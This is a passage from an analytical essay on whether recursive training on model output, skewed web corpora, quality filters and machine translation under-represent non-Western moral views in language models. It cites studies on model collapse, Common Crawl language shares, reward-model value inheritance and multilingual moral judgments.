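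*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses fixed shares for a different kind of filter. In its model, a user sees $K$ outputs and keeps one, as users of the image generator Midjourney do when they choose among four pictures. Each output $x$ has a reward $r(x)$ for how much users like it. The probability that a user keeps it is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, so users tend to keep better-liked outputs but sometimes choose others.

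If each new model trains only on the kept outputs, the probability of every output except those with the highest reward goes to zero over repeated rounds. Ferbach and colleagues connect this to the preference training that developers use for assistants. When $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds of this filtering and retraining have the same effect as one round of preference training in which the penalty $\beta$ for departing from the original model is set to $1/t$, so each additional round weakens that penalty.

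When the mix also contains human data, the next model's distribution is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = a\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + (1-a)\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the human data and $a$ is again the human fraction of the mix. $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower the frequency of $x$, and it always lies between 0 and $K$. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward (strictly, the average of $e^{r(x)}$) still rises above its level in the human data. But let $\lambda = (1-a)/a$ be the number of kept outputs per human example. If $\lambda$ is less than $1/(K-1)$, the distance from the human data, measured by KL divergence, never exceeds $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$.

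The equation also implies limits on any single view's share of the output. If the view's corpus share is $q$, its output share can't fall below $aq$, where $a$ is the human fraction of the mix, however much users dislike it. Under the same condition on $\lambda$, its output share can't rise above $q/(1-\lambda(K-1))$. For example, if users choose among four answers and 80% of the mix is human text, a view with a 2% corpus share stays between 1.6% and 8% of the output, whether 1% or 20% of people hold it.

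These limits assume that each model reproduces its training mix perfectly. The face generator stopped producing glasses even though photographs of people wearing them stayed in its training data, which suggests that real models may fall below the lower limit.

Mild preferences can have a large effect. Suppose users choose between a minority answer and a majority answer, and pick the minority one 40% of the time. While the minority view is rare, each round of choices multiplies its share by about 0.8, the same value of $k$ as in the worked example. A view with a 30% share of the corpus ends up with about 26% if half the mix is human text, and 12% if a tenth is.

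Ferbach and colleagues tested their results on CIFAR-10. When they used a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane as the reward, airplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. Rewarding confidence in any class, with no class singled out, still made the class proportions steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training mix, the proportions stayed roughly equal while the reward rose and levelled off.

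A smaller share of real data may not be enough. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports similar experiments in which hostile users chose misleading images. Adding real photographs moved the output closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount failed to counteract the hostile choices.

### Who does the selecting

These models don't specify whose preferences the reward represents. Ferbach and colleagues cite the documentation of one widely used set of rated images, which states that most raters came from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. They think a similar bias is likely in other human-curated collections of generated images. If so, the filter is skewed in the same direction as the human text that is supposed to stabilize the loop. That text would still limit how far the filter can move the output, but the output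 would be skewed from the start.

Real loops often have more than one filter. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, model a developer who selects what the model learns from and a public that selects which outputs to share. Each side has a set of content that it likes best. They assume that the original data becomes a vanishing fraction of the total and prove that:

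- if the two sets overlap, only the overlap survives;
- if the two sets don't overlap, only content from the developer's set survives, and the public's preferences decide which part of it.

In both cases, the surviving content keeps its initial relative proportions. Corpus share still matters among views that pass the filters, but a view that fails them disappears however large its share. A view could disappear even if neither side objects to it, because both like something else slightly better. The theorem depends on preferences never changing and on the training data having no lasting share of human data. With such a share, the lower limit from Ferbach and colleagues' equation would apply again.

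Preferences may not stay fixed, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose tastes change along with the outputs they see. It gives an algorithm for choosing the distribution of the reference data and its share of the training mix, to steer where repeated training settles. The original human text is then one of several possible choices of reference data.

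### Fresh human posts in every round

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran language models in a loop that comes close to a fixed-share design. They first fine-tuned a base model on 8,000 human posts. In each generation, the model wrote new posts, and the researchers added these and newly sampled human posts, 4,000 in all, to a pool. They then fine-tuned a new base model on 4,000 posts drawn from the pool, and continued for 20 generations. Each time, they picked the base model from four small ones with roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters. There was no filter, so any drift came from the models and the data.

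The main variable was the synthetic ratio, the fraction of each new batch that the model wrote. In a large collection of English tweets, a ratio of 1/16 caused almost no loss of quality or variety. Losses grew at 1/8 and again at 1/4, then levelled off at around 1/2. Above that ratio, the amount of human text in the batch made little difference. In the worked example, by contrast, every increase in the human fraction raised a view's final share.

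Results differed for other kinds of text. One collection of Reddit posts lost both quality and variety, while another lost little of either, as did tweets by US senators. For Wikipedia paragraphs, the largest drops came at intermediate ratios. Kovač and colleagues suggest that models learn more readily from synthetic text because it fits their existing tendencies, so a mix of human and synthetic text may act as if it contained much less human text. Their evidence is a toy simulation with whole numbers, which reproduced the pattern only when the simulated models favoured even numbers and the "human" data contained none. If the explanation is right, human text that goes against a model's tendencies does less to prevent drift than its share of the mix suggests.

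The researchers also ran 1,600 chains on 800 subsets of the data to find out why some subsets were more resistant than others. Subsets with a wider range of meanings or higher quality tended to lose less, and subsets with a more varied vocabulary lost more. The researchers suggest that developers could limit the damage by using only high-quality text. But the quality scores came from a language model that was told to give the top score only to posts on complex topics with advanced vocabulary and style. A developer who filtered text with a similar measure would favour formal, educated writing and whatever moral views are more common in it.

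In a further experiment, models were trained on a mix of Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia text. The properties of the human text from one site rarely predicted how output for another site changed. Only 3 of the 21 statistically significant effects crossed from one site to another. All 21 were effects on quality and variety, not on opinions. If opinions behave the same way, human text would help preserve opinions mainly within its own genre. A religious duty that is well represented in sermons might then still fade from a model's answers in the style of an advice forum.

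### What happened to political lean

Kovač and colleagues also studied political opinion, using about 95,000 tweets that US senators posted in 2021. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored each tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), with 50 as neutral. The researchers divided the tweets into left-wing and right-wing groups and built five sets of human data in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tweets came from the left-wing group. They ran the loop on each set and used the same Llama model to score the output.

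The result depended on where the human data started:

| Lean of the human data | Change in the output's average lean |
|---|---|
| strongly left or strongly right | the lean became weaker |
| moderately left | the lean became stronger |
| moderately right | the lean reversed, to the left |

Strongly partisan tweets on both sides became less common and neutral ones more common, while the proportions of moderate left and right tweets stayed about the same. Nearly all the output was still about politics. Excluding the neutral tweets made the asymmetry between left and right larger.

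One possible explanation for all three rows is that the models drift toward a resting point somewhat to the left of neutral. Data that starts far to either side would become less extreme as it moves toward that point, while moderately left-wing data would move further left and moderately right-wing data would cross the middle. Kovač and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, the resting point probably reflects the base models' pretraining, because every generation started from a fresh base model and so reintroduced whatever lean that model had learned.

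This complicates the argument's first premise, that anchoring holds a model near its human data. The starting lean of the human data affected both the size and the direction of the drift, but the output still moved away from that data, even though new human posts were added in every generation. A model trained on human data that leans toward Western views could therefore end up with a stronger or weaker lean than the data, depending on the model's own tendencies.

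The experiment also suggests that a view doesn't have to be rare to decline. Strongly right-wing tweets can't have been very rare in the set that contained only right-wing tweets, yet the output still moved toward neutral. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026) found something similar in grammar when five small models were trained repeatedly on their own output, with no human text added. The amount of sentence structure a feature required predicted its decline better than how common it was at the start. In one model, question marks fell by 92% while connecting words such as "however" more than doubled. These are features of style rather than opinions, but the changes are further evidence that models have tendencies that random sampling error doesn't explain.

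The results from the senators' tweets may not generalize, because the tweets came from about a hundred politicians in one country, all writing in English, and a single left–right score can't represent most moral disagreements, such as whether there is a duty to perform *shraddha*. Whether a lean counts as "reversed" also depends on where the scoring model puts the neutral point. If it scores mildly left-wing tweets as neutral, or neutral tweets as mildly left-wing, the boundary between a weaker lean and a reversed one would move.

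The result is also limited because the researchers used only supervised fine-tuning, on models far smaller than those most people use. A larger model might follow the human posts more faithfully, or it might have stronger tendencies of its own after preference training, and the experiment can't show which is more likely. The researchers measured only political lean. Neither Kovač and colleagues nor the researchers who studied filters followed a moral, cultural or religious view from one generation to the next.

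## Who and what is missing from pretraining text

The theorems and experiments on repeated training take the human data as given. The argument's second premise is that this data over-represents the moral views of English-speaking, Western and online writers. Four things could produce this skew. Some languages have far more web text than others, and some parts of the world publish far more of it. Within any country, only some people write for the public web. Finally, developers discard most of what crawlers collect, and their filters keep some writers' pages more often than others'.

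### Language

Most large pretraining corpora draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages. The nonprofit identifies the languages on each page with Compact Language Detector 2, which recognises 160 languages and can name up to three per page. The published language shares count only the first language the detector returns for each page.

Roughly 45% of pages in the 2024 crawls were in English. About 18% of the world's people speak English, most of them as a second language, so its share of pages is around two and a half times its share of speakers.

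The shortfalls at the other end are much larger. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, takes its language shares from Common Crawl's official statistics for an August 2026 crawl. Gujarati, with about 65.5 million native speakers, accounted for 0.0127% of pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, accounted for 0.0046%. Shares in proportion to their native speakers would be about 60 and 90 times as large, respectively. The 1.7 billion total in the report's title is much less reliable than these shares, because the report includes sourced speaker counts for only 7 of the 122 language codes that fall below 0.1%.

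Some of the lowest figures may be due as much to the language detector as to what is on the web. Eight language codes have a share of 0.0000%, including those for Gothic and Sumerian, which are extinct, but also Kashmiri, which has several million speakers.

In a crawl of two billion pages, Gujarati's 0.0127% share is still about 250,000 pages. This supports the claim that a model needs enough text expressing a view, not a proportionate amount, at least for views that are common among Gujarati speakers. But a view expressed on one in ten thousand of those pages would appear on only about 25.

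In the Common Crawl post *Expanding the Language and Cultural Coverage of Common Crawl*, Ortiz Suarez (2024) wrote that the organisation's data has "always been biased towards English content" and invited speakers of other languages to suggest websites. Common Crawl has since marked the post obsolete.

Developers then decide how much of each language to keep, so a corpus can have a higher share of English than the crawl it came from. In 2020, OpenAI reported that 93% of the words in GPT-3's training data were English. Meta reported in 2024 that about 8% of the tokens in Llama 3's training mix were multilingual text, with the rest being general knowledge, mathematics and code. Some open corpora leave out every language except English. The Common Crawl portion of the open corpus TxT360 contains only English documents, its developers explained in the thread *about language distribution*. They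 kept a page only if a detector ranked English first and gave it a score of at least 0.65.

### The dispute over how much of the web is English

The best-known figure for English's share of websites comes from W3Techs, a company that surveys web technology. Its *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that 49.5% of websites used English on 15 August 2026. Spanish was next at 6.0%, then German at 5.9%.

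The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet (OBDILCI), a civil society group, argues that this figure is more than double the true one because many websites exist in several languages. If a count records only one language per site, and records English whenever there is an English version, it leaves out the other versions.

OBDILCI's *MAIN Project* illustrates this with an imaginary web of five sites. One is in English only, one in English and French, one in English, French and Spanish, one in French only and one in Spanish only. Three of the five have an English version, so the one-language count puts English at 60%. But there are eight language versions in all, and three of the eight, or 37.5%, are English. The correction is

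$$\text{English share of versions} = \frac{\text{share of sites with an English version}}{\text{average number of language versions per site}}$$

which in the example is 60% divided by 1.6.

In June 2026 OBDILCI ran its own crawler on samples from a list of the million most-visited sites. *MAIN PROJECT 2* reports that 67.52% of the sites had an English version and that the average site had 3.41 language versions, which puts English at about 20%. OBDILCI calls this the share of web pages, but it is close to a share of language versions. A five-page English summary of a large German site would count as much as the German original, so the figure is a poor guide to how many words of each language a corpus would contain.

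The method has other weaknesses. The crawler could not process 46.92% of the sites, some of which blocked it. The group also had to extrapolate from the multilingual sites that its program could recognise, which it calls the main source of possible bias. When it varied the assumption behind this step widely, the English share stayed between 20% and 27%.

It is also uncertain whether W3Techs counts the way OBDILCI describes. W3Techs has published only part of its method, and OBDILCI's *MAIN PROJECT*, a comparison of rival counts, presents this description as a suspicion. The comparison gives the suspicion some support. A company that recorded only each site's main language put English at 51%, while another, which says it analysed 12 billion individual pages, put it at 26.3%. But the second company has not explained how it chose those pages.

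W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) shows English rising from 55.6% in 2015 to 63.6% in 2022, then falling to 49.3% by 2025. A change in which sites the company sampled, or how it counted them, seems more likely than such a rapid turn away from English in what people write.

OBDILCI also warns against treating the most-visited sites as the whole web, because the traffic rankings behind the list favour Western countries. Its separate estimates for the whole web, in OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026), barely change the figure for English but greatly raise those for several Asian languages:

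| Language | Websites (W3Techs) | Most-visited sites (OBDILCI) | Whole web, modelled (OBDILCI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.5% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Spanish | 6.0% | 6.1% | 7.7% |
| German | 5.9% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| Chinese | 1.3% | 2.9% | 19.0% |
| Arabic | 0.6% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Hindi | below 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| Bengali | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The last column contains estimates from a model. *The method behind the unprecedented production of indicators of the presence* (Pimienta, Blanco and Müller de Oliveira, 2023) describes the peer-reviewed method, which covers languages with more than a million native speakers. The model is based on the assumption that the amount of content in a language grows with its number of online speakers, with adjustments for factors such as traffic and the availability of software. OBDILCI puts the margin of error at about 20% either way. Because the link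 between speakers and content is assumed, the estimates can't show whether Hindi speakers publish as much as English speakers do. The estimate for Chinese is near 19% partly because, by OBDILCI's count, 17.6% of internet users speak it.

Even if OBDILCI is right about English, its correction may do little for moral diversity. On its figures, 37% of the most-visited sites are multilingual, with an average of 7.45 languages each, so about 70% of all the language versions are additional versions of a site already counted in another language. A hotel chain that translates its site into seven languages adds seven versions to the count, but the views on how to treat guests are the same in all of them. The correction lowers the English share of the web mainly by counting such versions, so it doesn't show that more of the web's authors come from outside the English-speaking world.

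### Place

Web addresses give a rough idea of where pages come from, since many end in a country code such as .ke for Kenya. Common Crawl groups these codes by continent, and in its 2026 crawls, 29.70% of pages had European addresses, 8.89% Asian, 2.97% South American and 0.61% African. Africa has about twice Europe's population, so Europe had roughly a hundred times as many pages per person.

This comparison leaves out the 44.95% of pages with addresses ending in .com or .net, which anyone can register. A Nigerian newspaper or an Indian temple may well use one. These pages are unlikely to close the gap for Africa, though. If a tenth of them were African, which seems generous, Africa's share would rise to about 5%, while the continent has about 19% of the world's people. The estimate for Asia is much less certain, because a larger share of the .com pages could be Asian.

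The African share grew from 0.03% in 2009 to 0.48% in 2019 and has grown less since. A site's address also shows where someone registered it, not where its writers grew up. A Ghanaian living in London may write for a .uk site, and a British charity may publish most of the text on a .ke site.

### Who writes

People who don't use the internet can't write for it. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people, about a quarter of humanity, remain offline (ITU, 2026). In high-income countries, 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Internet use is also higher among city dwellers than rural people (82% versus 63%), people aged 15 to 24 than everyone else (86% versus 74%), and men than women (79% versus 74%).

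These gaps affect a moral view's share of the text only if people offline hold it more or less often than people online. Suppose that 30% of people offline recognise a duty and 5% of people online do. Then 11% of all people recognise it, but only 5% of writers would, even if everyone online wrote equally often. The view's share would fall by more than half before any pages were crawled. Others might write about the duty on behalf of people offline, as ethnographers have done for the Koyukon, but that writing would often describe the view without arguing for it.

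Most people who are online leave little for crawlers to find. They read, watch videos and send private messages, and much of what they post is on platforms that restrict crawling. The people who write the pages that enter corpora can be unusual. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites surveys in which 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29, and in which women and girls made up 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors. Those surveys are old, but the sites matter more than their size suggests because developers have used both as standards of good writing. GPT-3's developers, for instance, trained a quality filter using Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to.

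### How a quality filter selects writers

Raw crawls contain a great deal of spam, menus and broken text, so every developer filters them. A typical process has four steps:

1. Extract the text of each page, detect its language, and discard pages in unwanted languages.
2. Apply simple rules, such as dropping pages that are very short or repetitive.
3. Remove duplicates.
4. Score the remaining pages for quality and keep the best.

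Language detection can also remove some writers' text more than others'. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight popular detectors on five older test sets and on web text that speakers of 109 language varieties had labelled. No detector did well on every kind of text. The older tests mostly use clean text, such as professional translations, and made many languages look easier to detect than they are on the web. *CommonLID* also cites earlier findings that even in English, detectors do worse on social media posts and non-standard varieties. A rule like TxT360's would remove an English page written in a dialect if the detector scored the page at 0.6.

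While building their test, the researchers used a detector to remove stray English lines, but it mistook so much Nigerian Pidgin, Shona, Southern Sotho, and Irish and Scottish Gaelic for English that they had to exempt those languages. A corpus builder who relied on such a detector would count some of this text as English. The test may understate detectors' errors, because the researchers found most candidate pages with existing detectors and so could rarely include text that all of those detectors miss.

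Quality scoring involves a more open choice about whose writing to prefer. In one common design, a developer collects reference texts that stand for good writing and trains a classifier to tell them apart from random web pages. A simple classifier gives page $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot f(x)+b)}}$$

where $f(x)$ records which words the page contains, $w$ gives each word a weight, and $b$ is a constant. Words that are more common in the reference texts than on ordinary pages tend to receive positive weights. The score therefore measures how much a page resembles the reference texts and not whether it is true, well argued or wise.

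GPT-3's developers used a classifier of this kind, with Wikipedia, books and the pages from Reddit links as the reference texts. They kept some low-scoring pages by chance. Their rule implies that a page with score $s$ survived with probability

$$(2-s)^{-9}$$

A page that scored 1 was always kept. The chance of being kept was 42% for a score of 0.9, 19% for 0.8 and 2.6% for 0.5. So two groups of writers whose typical scores differ by only 0.1 could end up with very different amounts of text in the corpus.

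Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality when they came from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its scores also didn't match other plausible measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary acclaim. The students all wrote in the same genre and country, so differences between countries could be larger, though the study didn't test this.

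*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan et al., 2024) examines 10.3 million passages in which website creators describe themselves. The researchers extracted the creators' interests, social roles and locations, then ran ten filters on their sites. Some quality filters acted like topic filters, and language detectors overlooked some English text from certain parts of the world. People who describe themselves on a website are not typical of everyone who writes online, but the comparison between filters doesn't require them to be.

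Newer filters often use a language model's judgment instead of a fixed set of reference texts. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus from 2024, the developers had a Llama model rate pages for educational value, then trained a classifier to imitate the ratings. Pages that teach like a school textbook score well on this scale. A personal account of caring for a dying parent might score poorly, even though it could contain far more moral reasoning.

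In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics, including religion, and 24 formats, such as news articles and personal blogs. They found that newer quality filters implicitly change the mix of both. This is good evidence that the filters don't remove bad pages equally from every subject. It is weaker evidence about moral views, because the religion category would include both sermons and attacks on them.

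A filter's effect on a view depends on how often it keeps pages expressing the view compared with other pages. Let $q$ be the view's share of the relevant text before filtering and $q'$ its share afterwards. If the filter keeps a fraction $f_v$ of the pages expressing the view and $f_o$ of the others, then

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{f_v}{f_o}$$

A filter can therefore discard 90% of all pages without changing the view's share, as long as it discards 90% of the view's pages and 90% of the others. But small differences compound, so a view that starts at 2% of pages ends at about 0.8% if each of the four steps keeps its pages 80% as often as other pages.

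Anchoring to human data would preserve the 0.8%, and collecting new human text wouldn't restore the rest if that text passed through the same filters. The filters could also raise a view's share well above its share of the raw web if its adherents write long, formal essays.

### Machine translation in smaller languages

Anchoring depends on developers being able to tell which text people wrote, but in languages with little web text, much of what looks like human writing may be machine translation.

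*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) examined sentences that appear on the web in several languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations tended to be, which suggests that machines produced them. In low-resource languages, this kind of text dominated the available translations and made up a large fraction of all web content in those languages. The material was also an unrepresentative sample of English writing, consistent with publishers translating low-quality English pages in bulk.

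Newer figures suggest that machine-translated text is growing, although they don't measure it directly. OBDILCI reports that the multilingual share of the web is rising quickly and attributes this to AI tools, but it does not count how many of the language versions machines produced. About 1% of the most-visited sites embed Google Translate, but they are a small part of all sites that use machine translation, since a publisher can also translate a page this way once and post the result.

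Suppose a Gujarati page about caring for elderly parents is a machine translation of an American advice column. It adds to the share of Gujarati in the corpus but expresses an American columnist's view. It is also model output, so a developer who kept it as human data would unknowingly be running a self-training loop, with a translation system as the first generation.

A cut-off date wouldn't solve this because, for smaller languages, a page's date is weak evidence that a person wrote it. Publishers were using machine translation long before 2022, the cut-off that Burden and colleagues favour. An Amharic corpus from 2021 could contain a lot of machine-written text, even though an English corpus from the same year may contain very little.

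### Language share and view share

The evidence so far makes it very likely that pretraining text over-represents English speakers, Europeans and people who are comfortable writing in public. The argument also requires that when people's text is missing, their moral views are missing too, which is plausible but much less certain.

*Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen et al., 2025) describes most large corpora as dominated by English and Western perspectives, and points out that a model is far more likely to have read about Christmas than about Diwali. A note adds that language and culture are not interchangeable. The evidence comes partly from counts of the resources available in each language and partly from tests in which models favour Western norms. Tests of models can't establish premise 2 by themselves, because inferring the text's skew from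 the models' answers assumes premise 3, that the text's proportions shape the answers.

English is the clearest example of the difference between language and culture. India has about 270 million English speakers and Nigeria about 125 million, together more than the United States. English text includes Nigerian sermons, Indian newspaper columns, Muslim legal opinions and centuries of translated scripture. It also includes fierce disagreement among people who share a country and an upbringing.

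Text in other languages contains disagreement too. Hindi writers, for example, disagree about *shraddha*, the Hindu rites for dead ancestors. The Arya Samaj, a Hindu reform movement that has published extensively in Hindi since the nineteenth century, rejects them and teaches that people's duty is to serve their parents while they are alive. Adding Hindi text to a corpus would add arguments on both sides, and the balance would depend on which Hindi writers publish online.

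The relation can be written as a sum. If language $l$ supplies a share $s_l$ of the relevant text, and a fraction $c_l$ of that text expresses a view, then the view's corpus share is

$$C = \sum_l s_l\, c_l$$

Counts like those from Common Crawl and W3Techs are estimates of $s_l$ and contain no information about $c_l$. Suppose that English supplies 45% of the relevant text and Hindi 1%, and that 0.5% of the English text and 20% of the Hindi text present performing *shraddha* as a duty. English then contributes 0.225 percentage points to the view's corpus share and Hindi contributes 0.2, so English supplies more of the text expressing the view than Hindi does, even though most English speakers have never heard of it. Doubling the amount of Hindi would raise the view's corpus share by about 0.2 points, as would raising the fraction of English text that expresses it from 0.5% to just over 0.9%.

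Measuring $C$ directly would require several steps that counting languages does not. Researchers would have to sample the final training mix, since filtering and repetition change the proportions, and weight each document by how often it is used in training. They would need to find the documents relevant to a particular moral question, separate those that express a view from those that only mention it, and identify translations and machine-written text. People who know the tradition would have to check the labels, because an outsider may mistake a standard argument within it for dissent. To calculate a coverage gap, the researchers would also need a survey of a stated population on the same question.

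The last step has a precedent in the study of language. *Corpus of Global Language Use* assembles 423 billion words of Common Crawl text from 158 countries and compares it with demographic data. A census can provide the number of people who speak a language, but it rarely records moral views, such as what people think the living owe the dead.

Rare views are also hard to sample. If one page in 10,000 bears on a question and 0.5% of those pages express a certain answer, then a random sample of two million pages contains about one that does. Nobody can read enough pages to find a hundred, so researchers would have to use a classifier. One that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of pages would return about 2,000 false matches for each real one. Searching for relevant terms first would help, but it would miss adherents who describe the view in words the researchers didn't think of.

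Published audits of corpora mostly count languages, topics and sources. The closest they come to counting views is in politics. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew large random samples from the training data of OLMo 2, a model whose developers released its full corpus, and used a classifier to label each document's political orientation. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones. This shows that researchers can measure opinion in a corpus when the developer publishes it, but most religious duties don't fit on a left-right scale. Researchers could adapt the method to count texts for and against the duty of *shraddha*, but they would also need matching survey answers to measure how far the duty's share of the corpus falls short of the share of people who accept it.

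## Whether the share of a view in the text decides what a model says

Even an exact count of the texts for and against a duty would describe only a model's training data. The argument's third premise is that skew in this data shapes the moral views a model expresses. The argument doesn't depend on the exact proportions in the worked example, but it fails if models express rare views about as readily as common ones.

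### Tracing answers to training text

Researchers can test the link directly only when a developer has published the corpus. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studied OLMo-7B, a base model trained on Dolma, a corpus anyone can search. The researchers had the model complete sentences about what a neighbour from a given culture was probably eating or wearing, and collected 300 completions on each topic for each of 110 cultures. They used a second model to extract the foods and garments.

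For each item, such as biryani, they then searched the corpus in four steps:

1. Find the documents that contain both the item and the name of a culture for which the model had produced it.
2. Keep those in which the item and the culture appear near each other and the culture is prominent. Prominence is $\log_2(m/o)$, where $m$ is the number of times the document names the culture and $o$ is the number of times it names all other cultures. A score of 0 or more is enough. A document with a score between −1 and 0 counts only if the two names are within two sentences of each other.
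3. Divide the number of documents kept by the number that contain the item at all.
4. Compare the result across cultures. If one culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, conclude that the model memorized the item's link to that culture.

By this test, the model had memorized biryani as Indian. The number of foods it had memorized for a culture rose with the number of documents mentioning that culture (rank correlation 0.67), and the same was true of clothing (0.54). The model had memorized at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45.

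The method probably produces part of this correlation. When two cultures compete for the same item, the one with more documents has more chances to score highly in step 3. A rank correlation also shows only that cultures with more text tend to have more memorized items, not that the two rise in proportion.

The mix of answers is stronger evidence. Generic foods such as chicken and rice were 4% of the distinct foods the model named but 79% of its food answers. Generic garments such as jeans were 11% of the distinct garments and 91% of the clothing answers. Memorized items made up about 4% of food answers and less than 1% of clothing answers on average, although the food share ranged from zero for Trinidad to 42% for Mexico. Almost every generic garment appeared in the corpus at least 1,000 times as often as the memorized ones.

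Common content therefore displaced rare content even though every prompt named a culture. The model also attributed items it had memorized from well-documented cultures to other cultures, such as kimonos to Koreans. On moral questions, a model might similarly answer every question about what the living owe the dead with a remark about honouring their memory, whatever religion the user names.

Li and colleagues did not test that, and findings about food may not carry over to moral views. A model can learn to link "biryani" with "India" from any document that puts the two words near each other, whoever wrote it, but a document can mention *shraddha* without expressing the view that it is a duty. The study also covers only one family of models, and memorization generally increases with model size, so a larger model might recall more about cultures with little text.

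A stronger test would be to train the same model several times. One set of runs would vary only the number of documents expressing a view, and another would keep that number fixed while the rest of the corpus grew. If the view appeared less often in the model's answers as the corpus grew, its share of the text would matter as well as the number of documents expressing it. This experiment is expensive, but searching the corpus of a finished model can't replace it.

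### What reward models inherit from base models

Few people use a base model directly, so the text's influence also has to survive preference training. The objective for that stage, with its penalty $\beta$ for moving away from an earlier model, has an exact solution. For two possible answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, it implies

$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

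The first fraction on the right is the odds in the earlier model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If that model is 20 times as likely to give a common view as a rare one and the reward model scores the two equally, the finished assistant keeps the 20-to-1 odds. The rare view would need a score about $3\beta$ higher to make the odds even.

The base model also affects the scores, because developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. It compared how each model ranked words from a psychological dictionary as answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the versions asked for the worst thing instead. Some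 words concern agency, or individual goals (success, ability), and others concern communion, or relationships (love, family).

On the "greatest thing" question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers to the "greatest thing" question, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and none for the Gemma-based models. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words before any preference training.

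Developers may have used different preference data for different models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own models, starting from small Llama and Gemma models and using the same comparisons and training settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then persisted. In other runs, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. More data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two models close together.

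Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion more strongly than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from both the Gemma and Llama models even after training on 100,000 comparisons. A gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 preferences, possibly because that team used a technique that preserves more of the base model.

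These experiments are good evidence that values carry over from a base model and can persist through later training on human judgments. They don't show which texts the values came from. Meta and Google have not published the corpora, and their two model families also differ in design and training. Both companies trained these models on mostly English text, so the English share can't fully explain the difference between "freedom" and "love". A single word is also very different from a moral position supported by reasons.

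### Changing the language

If a view's share of the text affects what a model says, then asking in Hindi might draw more on what Hindi writers have said, and the user could change the starting point for the answer by switching languages.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 openly available models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of its four sets of dilemmas came with judgments from people in each of the six languages, so neither translation nor American annotators could give English an advantage. Even so, the models agreed most with people's judgments in English. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.75 in English, about 0.6 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On dilemmas of Chinese origin judged by Chinese annotators, the models did slightly better in Russian and English than in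 Chinese.

Changing the language therefore changed the verdicts without bringing them closer to those of its speakers. But a low score in Hindi may arise because the models apply foreign values, because they process Hindi poorly, or for some other reason, and a count of wrong verdicts can't show which.

Farid and colleagues had a second model label the ethical frameworks in explanations that Qwen-3.5-27B wrote. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common in every language except Hindi, where duty-based ethics came first. Appeals to divine command accounted for 3% or less in all six languages, including Arabic. Qwen seems to use the same style of moral reasoning across languages, with Hindi as a partial exception. But an expert checked only 40 of the labels, all for English or Hindi explanations, so the Arabic result depends on the accuracy of the second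 model's labels.

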